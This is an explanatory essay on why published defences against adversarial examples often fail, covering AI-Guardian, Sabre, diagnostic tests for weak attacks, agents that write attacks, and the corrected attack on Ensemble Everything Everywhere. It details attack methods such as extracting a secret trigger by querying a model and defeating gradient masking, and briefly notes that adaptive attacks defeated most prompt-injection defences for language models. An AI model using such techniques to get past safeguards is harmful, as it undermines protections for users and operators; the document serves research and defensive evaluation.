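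Another experiment let the attacker overwrite the central 90% of the image, and attacks reportedly succeeded less than 15% of the time. Carlini's blog post calls this impossible, while his paper says it is "exceptionally unlikely" but not mathematically impossible. The paper is right, because a model could in principle classify images using only their borders. But MNIST images are 28 pixels wide with the digit near the middle, so the attacker could change everything except a border roughly one pixel wide, which is nearly always blank. The attacker could paste in a different digit, and a model that classifies digits accurately would have to classify the image as the new digit.

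The last warning sign concerned AI-Guardian's trigger, which must stay secret for the defense to be secure. Carlini objected that Zhu and colleagues had not tried to extract it by querying the model. Their conference poster does report that existing tools for detecting backdoors and inverting models failed to find the trigger. But those tools weren't designed to attack AI-Guardian, so this was a non-adaptive test.

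An adaptive test was not hard to devise from the description of the defence. The trigger covers certain pixels of the incoming image, so the user's values for those pixels do not affect the output. An attacker can submit a black image, then change one pixel at a time and see whether the output changes. This takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28 image, and it found the covered pixels exactly on all 100 models that Carlini trained. He then worked out how the labels were scrambled and what pattern the trigger contained, again without error on all 100.

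Once he knew the secrets, he attacked the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, at a bound of 0.25. The models' accuracy fell to 0%, and 92% of the attacks produced the wrong label he had chosen. He says in his introduction that robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% seems to be the share of targeted attacks that missed the chosen label, since none of the images was still classified correctly. GPT-4, a language model, wrote all of the attack code from his instructions. Zhu and colleagues, who had released their source code and discussed the defence with him, acknowledged that the attack worked.

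### Sabre

A year later the same conference accepted *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a defence that filters adversarial noise out of an image and reconstructs the image before classifying it. According to Carlini's blog post, *Sabre* reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a bound of 0.5, several times the limit on accuracy at that bound.

The other warning sign was that accuracy rose under attack, from 83% to 94% according to the post. On 10,000 images, an attack meant to cause errors would have reduced them from about 1,700 to about 600.

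Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from its inputs, which raises its accuracy. Carlini answered that $\text{attack}(x) = x$, which returns the image unchanged, would then be a stronger attack than any they had used.

Diallo and Patras may well be right about where the number came from. A filter can process altered images better than the originals, particularly if its designers tuned it for altered ones. An attack with a bug can also push misclassified images back towards the correct label. But in either case, the figure doesn't measure robust accuracy. An attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy could be at most 83%, and an attacker who did nothing would cause almost three times as many errors as the attack in the paper. The reply would have been valid if the figures had different denominators, for example if the attacks had been run only on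 images that Sabre already classified correctly, but Diallo and Patras did not give that explanation.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini traces the failed attacks to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The plot showed only that something was wrong with the attack.

The errors in both papers are visible because the papers reported accuracy at larger perturbation bounds than they had to. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation bound and extending the plot until attacks always succeed. Zhu and colleagues extended their plot past the end of the pixel scale, and Diallo and Patras extended theirs to 0.5. If they had stopped at 0.3, the usual bound on MNIST, reviewers could not have used the grey-image check. According to Carlini, the strongest papers report about 95% accuracy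 at that bound, so a high number would not have looked strange.

### How often accepted evaluations fall

Most wrong evaluations are harder to spot than these two. The best early evidence on how common they are is the study by Athalye and colleagues, because it covered a whole group of defences accepted at one conference, ICLR 2018. They broke seven of the nine defences, one of them only partially. That rate is high, but the sample is small and all nine papers are from one year.

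Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they studied in 2020, but this result is less useful as a failure rate because they chose which defences to study. It does show that a defence can fail even after its own designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. Selection is even stronger in papers that break a single defence. Carlini says he chose AI-Guardian from the hundreds of defences published each year because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". By 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defences, but calculating a failure rate from that would require knowing how many others he looked at and didn't attack.

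The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested a dozen recent defences meant to stop users or hostile documents from making a model misbehave. Adaptive attacks defeated most of them, even though the original papers had often reported that attacks very rarely succeeded.

An award doesn't guarantee that a paper's results are correct either. ICML 2022 gave an outstanding paper award to *Privacy for Free*, in which Dong, Zhao and Lyu studied dataset condensation, a technique that replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. They argued that it also protects the people whose data was in the original set. They supported this with a theoretical analysis and tests against membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was used in training.

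Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied within months in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (2022). They found major flaws in both the theory and the experiments, and concluded that the original paper contained no statistically significant evidence that condensation protects privacy better than a naive baseline. They also cited earlier published results in which DP-SGD, the standard method of training with a formal privacy guarantee, achieved better accuracy and a provably lower attack success rate. A reviewer could have made this comparison from the literature alone. The refutation removes the evidence for the claim but does not prove that condensation gives no privacy.

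Nobody knows how many accepted results are wrong, partly because few people check. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that arXiv had one paper re-evaluating earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones. One re-evaluation paper can cover a dozen defences, so the share that goes unchecked is smaller than this ratio suggests. Checking is also slow when authors do not release code. In the ICLR 2018 study, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

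### Why reviewers miss them

Carlini guesses at some explanations in his blog post. He suspects that reviewers don't realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. He argues that a reviewer who knew no complexity theory would still send a claimed proof that P = NP to an expert, but a claim of near-perfect robustness doesn't seem to cause the same alarm. He adds that the reviewers of these papers either lacked the expertise to assess them or were too overworked to do it properly. The conference keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell which, or whether one reviewer raised the problem and the others overruled it.

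Lack of expertise explains the missed errors in AI-Guardian and Sabre more convincingly than overwork does. Even an overworked reviewer who knows about the grey image could make the check in less than a minute. Without that knowledge, a reviewer sees only a slowly declining curve, which is what a good defence should produce. Security conferences also cover subjects from cryptography to hardware, so a paper on image classifiers may go to reviewers who have never attacked one.

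But a lack of expertise can't explain every error that review missed. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have many machine learning specialists among their reviewers, and they still accepted the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues later defeated. In most of those cases, reviewers would have had to find a working attack to see the error. Carlini writes in the AI-Guardian paper that breaking a published defence typically takes an experienced attacker a few hours and no new technical ideas. That is a lot of time to ask of a volunteer with several other submissions to read.

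The load on those volunteers has grown. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020. New reviewers join as submissions increase, so the number of papers per reviewer need not rise as quickly, but many of the new reviewers have less experience. They may miss more errors as a result, though this is hard to measure.

Reviewers may also prefer the papers most likely to be wrong. Suppose that ten submissions describe defences that each have a true robust accuracy of 50%. Nine groups test theirs with a good attack and report about 50%, while the tenth has a bug in its attack and reports 90%. A reviewer who looks for the largest improvement will choose the tenth. Zhu and colleagues reported an improvement of 30.9% over the best earlier work with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which would be an outstanding result if it were true.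 This kind of selection can happen without anyone being careless after the original bug. If so, accepted papers should contain a higher share of understated attack results than submitted ones, but testing this would require re-running the attacks in rejected papers too.

Reviewers usually do not examine the code either, and they may not have it when they write their reviews. Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, run artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check whether a paper's code works and reproduces its results. This normally happens after the acceptance decision. It can also miss a bug in the attack code, because running the code again will usually produce the same wrong number, as it did with DeepSec's single-step attack.

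Surveys of published papers suggest that review also misses many flaws of other kinds. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, such as unrepresentative data and test data that leaks into training. Every paper had at least three. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers of security research on language models for nine pitfalls and found at least one in each. Many of these pitfalls may leave a paper's main conclusion intact, so the counts aren't rates of wrong results. But they make it less likely that bad luck with reviewers explains why review missed the errors in AI-Guardian and Sabre.

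Carlini asked conferences, and this one in particular, to develop better processes. They could, with little effort, require every defence paper to report results at a bound where the correct answer is known, such as 0.5 for a classifier that must always return a label. Authors could no longer avoid the check by ending the plot at a smaller bound, and a reviewer would need no special knowledge to compare the reported number with 10%. Authors whose attack failed the test would probably find the fault before submitting. Some faulty attacks would still pass, because an attack can succeed at 0.5, where almost any large change works, and still fail on nearly every input at 0.1.

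## Errors that appear only when the code is run

Some weak attacks can't be detected from the published numbers. One way to detect them is to run the attack on an image known to have an adversarial example within the bound and check whether the attack finds one. If researchers already knew where a defended model's adversarial examples were, they would not need this test, so Zimmermann and colleagues changed the model slightly to plant adversarial examples in it.

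### Planting adversarial examples

Most image classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a last layer that turns the features into a score for each class. The test replaces only the last layer, so the rest of the defended model behaves as before. For each test image $x$, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Draw random images from well inside the perturbation bound around $x$, and add $x$ itself. These are the inner images. Then draw other random images at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ from $x$. These are the boundary images.
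2. Run both sets through the unchanged layers and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the features "inner" or "boundary". If it cannot separate the two sets perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on $x$ against the model with the new last layer.
5. Record whether the attack finds an image within the bound that the model labels "boundary".

The model labels $x$ "inner" and gives every boundary image the other label. Each boundary image is within the allowed changes to $x$, so at least one adversarial example must exist. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

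The attack that Sarkar and colleagues used to evaluate their defence scored 0.04, so it missed the planted examples on 96% of the images. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to look through the code, where they found the batch normalisation bug. With the bug fixed and more PGD steps, the attack scored 1.0.

A high score means little if the planted examples are easy to hit by chance, so the researcher also runs a random attack, which tries about as many random images as the real attack has steps. She can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner images or by moving its dividing line closer to the boundary images. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the real attack almost always succeeds. If the random attack then succeeds nearly as often, passing the test is not evidence that the real attack works well. Without this comparison,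 authors who can adjust the difficulty themselves could keep easing the test until their attack passed.

The score also reflected the strength of three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The model had 32.3% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.2% under AutoPGD, and 0.7% under FAB, another attack in AutoAttack. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

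Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' defence, which ignored the detector, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one.

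All thirteen published evaluations were flawed, and the test flagged eleven of them. One of the two it missed was the evaluation of the defence by Sen and colleagues, where the code steered the attack away from the predicted label instead of the true one. The modified model classifies every starting image correctly, so the two labels always match and the mistake has no effect. In the other case, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

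Passing the test shows only that the attack can find the planted examples. The model's own adversarial examples may be harder to find, and the attack may still be run with the wrong settings. The test also needs adapting for a classifier without an ordinary last layer, and for some designs this may be impossible.

### Six signs of a failing search

A low score on this test doesn't show what is wrong with the attack. To find the cause, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues monitored the attack's search and defined six warning signs, most of which have a standard remedy (*Indicators of Attack Failure*, 2021).

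| Warning sign | How a program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Noisy loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
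| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong model attacked | The image fools the simplified model used for the search but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Failure without a bound | The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit | A different loss |

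The researcher checks for the first two signs on a few images before running the full attack, because neither problem goes away with more images. The last two remedies usually require understanding the defence, and Pintor and colleagues do not claim to have automated them.

The versions of PGD in the four most popular Python attack libraries had a bug. They returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of one defence with a very noisy loss, the attack discarded a success in this way on 23% of the images. Keeping the earlier images would apparently have lowered the robust accuracy from the reported 67% to about 44%, with no other change to the attack.

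Pintor and colleagues tried their method on seven published defences, most of which they already knew had flawed evaluations. Every original evaluation showed at least one sign. The original robust accuracies ranged from 32% to 95%, and the remedies brought all of them down to 9% or less. Two models with sound evaluations, one undefended and one adversarially trained, showed none of the signs.

They also examined six stronger models, five of them from RobustBench, and found the last sign in all six. They called all six evaluations unreliable, a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. They tried the unlimited attack on only ten images per model, and for five of the six models it failed on five or fewer. A search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255 of it. They also didn't produce an attack that lowered any of the reported accuracies.

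Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can be unsound even if it shows none of the six signs. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. The signs also concern only why an attack fails, so they do not help find overstated results, such as an attack that succeeds by exceeding the perturbation bound.

### Loss surfaces and removed parts

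Researchers can also plot the loss surface that the attack searches. They choose two directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and compute the loss at $x + a v_1 + b v_2$ for many values of $a$ and $b$. Pintor and colleagues take $v_1$ to be the direction from the attack's starting point to its end point. Flat terraces suggest that the gradient is missing, a jagged surface suggests noise, and a plateau around the end point suggests that the search got stuck.

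These plots are more useful for explaining a failure than for ruling one out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and the plot shows only two directions. The surface can look smooth in those two even when there is an adversarial example in another direction. The plot also won't show whether the attack is using the wrong label or the wrong bound.

If a defence has several parts, a researcher can remove them one at a time and rerun the attack. If the attack starts working once a part is gone, that part was either giving real protection or only obstructing the attack's search. To find out which, she puts the part back and attacks the full model with a smooth stand-in for that part's gradient.

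Das and colleagues proposed a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Because compression has no usable gradient, they attacked the model without it and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Pintor and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a version of the defence and measured 74% robust accuracy. On 78% of the images, the attack fooled the model without the compression but not the full defence. When they used a stand-in for the compression and a stronger objective, the accuracy fell to about 1%, which shows that the compression had mostly been obstructing the attack's search for images that fool the model.

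Their version also had a second part that distorts gradients, a modified output layer, and they used a stand-in for that too. Removing only one of the two parts might have made little difference because the other would still have obstructed the attack, so removing parts one at a time can miss this kind of overlap.

### The same attack for everyone

Standardised attacks such as AutoAttack prevent a different kind of error. When a leaderboard's operators run AutoAttack themselves, neither a bug in the defence paper's attack code nor the step size used in that paper can affect the result. One of the seven defences that Pintor and colleagues studied had kept 48% accuracy under an attack of only ten PGD steps, but each of the two PGD variants in AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

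Using several attacks also helps, because they fail on different defences. Against defensive distillation, a training method that makes a model's gradients vanish, the PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss left the model with 99% accuracy, while the variant with a different loss left it with 0%. Against a defence that uses detectors, the cross-entropy variant left 3% and the other left 68%. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it, so the more successful variant decides the result in both cases.

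AutoAttack is less reliable when a defence needs a custom attack. Against a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, the two AutoAttack attacks tested each reduced accuracy to 12%, while the attack that Pintor and colleagues had repaired reduced it to 0%. Against the JPEG defence, the stronger of the two reduced accuracy to 51%, and the repaired attack reduced it to about 1%. The full AutoAttack might have done better, since these tests used only two of its four attacks.

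AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench marks an entry as potentially flawed if the gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones. Pintor and colleagues point out that this mark can miss flawed evaluations, because the gradient-free attack may fail too. Researchers can also run AutoAttack while designing a defence and keep the changes that lower its success rate, which may produce a defence that stops AutoAttack but few other attacks.

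### Recording a break

Designing an attack for a particular defence still takes human work. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) is an unusually complete record of that work, with every keystroke of a session that lasted almost two and a half hours. Carlini's target was a defence by Shan and colleagues that was about to appear at CCS, a security conference. Shan and colleagues had planted easy adversarial examples in their model as a honeypot, so that attacks would find these examples and a detector would recognise them. Zimmermann and colleagues later planted examples to test attacks rather than to catch them.

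The measure here is the detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give clean images the higher scores.

Carlini spent the first 26 minutes setting up the code that Shan and colleagues shared, and then wrote an ordinary PGD attack. At about 44 minutes, he confirmed that it gave the same result as the attack in the paper. He considers this step necessary because a mistake in his own setup could otherwise look like a weakness in the defence. He began a stronger attack at 59 minutes.

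After 72 minutes, a better loss and some tuning had brought the AUC down to 0.40. Before concluding that he had broken the defence, he tested the adversarial images on a clean copy of its code. An attacker who has been editing code for an hour may have changed the defence by accident, and testing on a clean copy would reveal this.

He then split the loss into two modes, and the attack chose between them based on whether the image already fooled the classifier or already got past the detector. The AUC fell to 0.25 after 116 minutes, and finally to 0.017 after more tuning and a longer run. Some of the changes he tried made no difference, and he left them out.

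Carlini concludes that breaking a published defence is often a mechanical process. The recording supports that conclusion for this defence, but it shows an attacker who had already broken many defences and was working from the original code. A single successful session also doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

### Agents that write attacks

If breaking defences is mostly mechanical, software should be able to do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do all of it. AI agents received the code of a defence, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images so that the defended model misclassified them. An agent succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its original value.

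The benchmark has 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be easy to study, and 51 implementations taken from real research code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The preprint is inconsistent about the 13% figure, giving 6 of 51 (12%) in one place and 9 of 51 in a figure caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

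Most of the failures came before the attack itself. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 of these and PGD on 11. One agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with one that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library.

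Carlini and colleagues tried to run the published code of 211 papers and, after a few hours' work on each, succeeded with only 46. They do not suggest that the other papers are wrong, since the failures usually came from outdated libraries and missing instructions.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented newer results for the benchmark at ICML 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. More capable models have appeared since then, so agents can probably break more than 37% of the real defences now. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on attacks that agents devise against language models, argues that any new defence should at least be tested against such agents.

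An agent may fail to break a defence only because of an old software library, so its failure is almost no evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful break in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original method either, because they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

### Programs that look for errors in papers

Other researchers have used language models to look for mistakes without running any attacks. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The team examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but human reviewers rated 86 as potentially substantive. In a separate test,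 the checker found 60% of the errors the team had planted in five of their own papers.

The checker was wrong in 17% of its flags, and a conference would have to deal with those flags one by one. At an average of 4.7 flags per paper, 21,000 submissions would produce almost 100,000 flags, roughly 17,000 of them false if the same share held. The true share may differ because the checker's own developers decided which flags were correct and chose only papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

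Newer systems find more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of the errors in the machine learning papers. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies without planted errors. Results from three leading models given the same prompt spanned a range of about 50 percentage points. Language models gave most of the verdicts, although the team used software to check some of the mathematics and numbers.

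Missing information seems to be harder to notice than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were passages he had deleted. He did not measure false positives. Overlooking omissions would also matter for attack results, because many understated results come from an attack that nobody ran, and the paper may contain no incorrect statement about it.

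A checker that reads only the paper also can't see a bug in the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave 22 models papers with their code and asked them to find where the two disagreed. The best models found 46.7% of 92 real mismatches collected from bug trackers and reproduction reports. The paper's definition of a mismatch excludes plain bugs, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could find an error like the batch normalisation one.

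The closest work on security papers is *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* by Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026). Their agent set up the code for 28% of the security papers whose code human evaluators had managed to run. A separate tool looks for seven common pitfalls in a paper's text and reaches an F1 score above 92%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. They tested this tool on the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had labelled, where some pitfalls are very common. If a pitfall occurs in 27 of 30 papers, a program that always reports it gets an F1 of about 95%, so the tool's score may be less impressive than it looks.

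Heye and colleagues also cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on machine learning in security. Only 298 of the papers came with code or data, and only 20% of the code they tested gave the published results. Much of this literature is therefore hard for a person or an agent to check by running the code.

None of these studies measured how well a checker finds wrong attack results specifically. A software security audit, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), suggests that an automated checker should not rely on an attack's own report of success. It examined code from papers in which AI agents test whether software vulnerabilities are real, and found that the code's built-in success checks wrongly reported success in 7 of 19 control cases. An agent that reran this code and accepted its result would have repeated those errors. Carlini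 avoids this problem by testing the saved images on a clean copy of the defence.

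## The wrong attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere and its correction

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that they had reduced the robust accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a new defence, almost to zero. But their attack had a bug that let it change pixels by many times the amount the rules allowed. They acknowledged the error soon after one of the defence's designers found it. In their corrected evaluation, published in February 2025, they still found the defence much less robust than its designers had claimed.

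### The defence

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). A neural network processes a picture layer by layer, and they noticed that an adversarial example does not fool all the layers equally. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until the network classifies it as a car, the features in the middle layers still look mostly like those of a dog, as Fort wrote when announcing the work in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*. The defence therefore attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their predictions.

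The defence also makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, enlarges the smaller copies and feeds the whole stack to the network. An attacker's changes have to work at every resolution, whatever the noise.

A plain average would be a poor way to combine the layers, because an attacker could push one layer to an extreme score that outweighs all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead use a rule called CrossMax, which they based on the Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If $Z_{i,c}$ is the score that layer $i$ gives to class $c$, the rule has three steps:

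1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives to that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or another score from a fixed place in the ranking.

The class with the highest result wins. Suppose three layers look at an altered picture of a dog, and the attacker has fooled only the last one:

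| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog after step 1 | Car after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Last | 0 | 30 | −30 | 0 |

The plain average of the original scores is 2.3 for "dog" and 11 for "car", so the attacker would win. Step 2 of CrossMax changes nothing here because the highest score in each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so CrossMax outputs "dog", and the attacker has to fool a second layer to change that.

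Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255. Without adversarial training, they reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, which they described as comparable with the top three models, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which they described as 5% better than the best dedicated approach. With some adversarial training, the reported accuracies rose to 78% and 51%.

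AutoAttack was a doubtful test for this design because the defence is randomised, and RobustBench's leaderboard had excluded such defences. The observation about middle layers also came from attacks built to fool the network's final answer. An attacker who knows that the other layers vote will try to fool those as well.

### The first attack

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published their attack in a short note, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They argued that the defence scored well because its randomness and its way of combining layers masked the gradients.

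The dog example shows how CrossMax can mask a gradient. The median score for "car" is −1, which comes from the second layer alone. If the attacker raises the first layer's adjusted score for "car" from −3 to −2, the median stays at −1, so the gradient of the final score does not reflect her progress towards fooling that layer. With a plain average, every layer's score would contribute to the gradient. The noise adds a second problem by making the gradients stochastic.

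Both problems have known remedies, BPDA and EOT, and the four critics used standard techniques of this kind. They reported that robust accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

Their attack worked in rounds. Each round was a complete run of PGD, and it started from the altered image that the previous round had produced. Continuing from the last image is a sensible way to search, as long as the program still measures the perturbation bound from the original picture. The critics' program measured it from the last image. If $x$ is the original and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after round $k$, the program should have enforced the first of these conditions but enforced the second:

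$$\|x^{(k)} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \|x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Under the second condition, each round can change a colour value by up to another $\varepsilon$, so the total change after $k$ rounds can be as large as $k\varepsilon$. A value that started at 120 could reach 128 after the first round, 136 after the second, and 255, the top of the scale, after the 17th.

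*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, which Fort published in January 2025, traces the bug to how the surrounding code called the PGD function. The function itself was correct. It started its search from the image it received and clipped every change to within 8/255 of that image. The surrounding code passed in the original image in the first round but the altered image in later rounds, so in those rounds the function both started from the altered image and centred the allowed range on it.

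Fort reran the code and measured the largest change after each of the first four rounds:

| Rounds | Largest change the code allowed | Largest change Fort measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | within 8/255 |
| 2 | 16/255 | 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 24/255 | 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 32/255 | 30.5/255 |
| 10 | 80/255 | – |
| 20 | 160/255 | – |

The measured changes are slightly below the limits, so no colour value moved by the full 8 in the same direction every time. The measurements cover only the most altered value, and most of the picture may have changed less.

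### Ten times the bound or twenty

Fort's abstract says that the attack exceeded the bound of 8/255 by up to a factor of 20, while the critics' corrected paper gives a factor of 10. The factor of 20 is a limit: the attack ran for 20 rounds by default, and each round could add a change of up to 8/255, for a total of 160/255, or about 0.63 on the scale from 0 to 1. The factor of 10 is close to the largest change in an adversarial image that Fort shows from the critics' code, which was 83/255. Ten rounds allow only 80/255, so this image must have gone through at least eleven.

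The difference affects how much can be learned from the faulty numbers. From the sixteenth round onwards, the allowed change was at least 128/255, just over half the scale, so the attacker could have turned any picture into the plain grey rectangle described earlier. A classifier that has to return a label then cannot exceed about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100, and the reported 4% and 1% are within those limits. If every image had used the full allowance, even a perfect defence could have scored about this low, and the results would not have been evidence about this defence.

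At 83/255, or about 0.33, the grey-image limit does not apply, but the changes are easy to see, as Fort shows by printing the picture beside an ordinary adversarial example. Nobody has published the distribution of sizes over all the test images, so the share of changes larger than half the scale is unknown. That share doesn't affect the verdict on the first version's figures, because the stated bound was 8/255 and an attack that exceeds it by any amount doesn't count as a success.

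### How the error came to light

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own version, which tracked the size of the changes, but could not get consistent results. This did not show who was wrong, since his version might have been the weaker attack. He then read the critics' code in a private repository and found the bug in the lines that let the changes accumulate. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with his assessment by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, wrote publicly: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

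Fort had an obvious interest in discrediting an attack on his own defence, but his account of the bug doesn't depend on trusting him. He printed the relevant code and gave the measured changes round by round, and the attack's authors agreed with him. He also wrote twice that they had not known about the problem.

The team's experience may have made the mistake harder to notice. Carlini had broken more than 30 defences by then, and Tramèr had led the study that defeated thirteen. Attacks had reduced the accuracy of so many defences to almost 0% that another such result would not have looked suspicious. The program also produced no warning, because each run of PGD stayed within the bound it had been given.

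The diagnostic tests by Zimmermann et al. and Pintor et al. are designed to detect only weak attacks, so finding this error required comparing the final images with the originals.

### The corrected evaluation

The critics replaced their paper on 4 February 2025, almost eight weeks after Tramèr's public acknowledgement and two weeks after Fort's note. They changed the title, which had ended with "is not robust", to the neutral *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They open the new version with a notice of the error and thank Fort for finding it. They also added authors who had been evaluating the defence at the same time, including Croce and Hein, the designers of AutoAttack.

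The results, including those that the authors replaced, are:

| Robust accuracy at 8/255, except where stated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard attack | 62% | 48% |
| First version of the adaptive attack (exceeded the bound) | 4% | 1% |
| Corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

The corrected attack keeps every altered image within 8/255 of the original. It still averages gradients over many draws of the noise, which takes a lot of computation. With 100 draws per step, an attack of 100 steps on 100 images needs a million gradient computations. Attacking all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would need a hundred million, which is probably why the team used only 100 images.

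A sample of that size limits the precision of the results. If the share of images that survive the attack is $p$ and the sample has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100}} \approx 0.031 .$$

The standard error is about 3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 result and 3.5 for CIFAR-100. The 95% intervals are roughly 6% to 19% for CIFAR-10 and 9% to 22% for CIFAR-100, so the difference between 11% and 14% may be chance. The team ran the random defence ten times on each image, which reduces the noise from the defence but not from the choice of images.

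The main finding does not depend on that precision. The adaptive attack broke about 51 more images out of 100 than the standard attack on CIFAR-10, and about 34 more on CIFAR-100. All of those images had adversarial examples within the bound, but the standard attack's search did not find them. The charge of gradient masking therefore still holds after the correction.

### What the defence keeps

The first version of the attack paper reported that the attack removed 58 of the defence's 62 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47 of its 48 on CIFAR-100. The corrected reductions are 51 and 34 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan still overstated their defence's robustness, but the correction is substantial, since it raises the robust accuracy left after the attack on CIFAR-100 from 1% to 14%.

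Fort's note describes the remaining robustness as "non-trivial". That is fair for the 14% on CIFAR-100, where a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 1%. It is harder to defend for the 11% on CIFAR-10, where the same classifier would score 10% under any attack. The adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty PGD steps at this bound.

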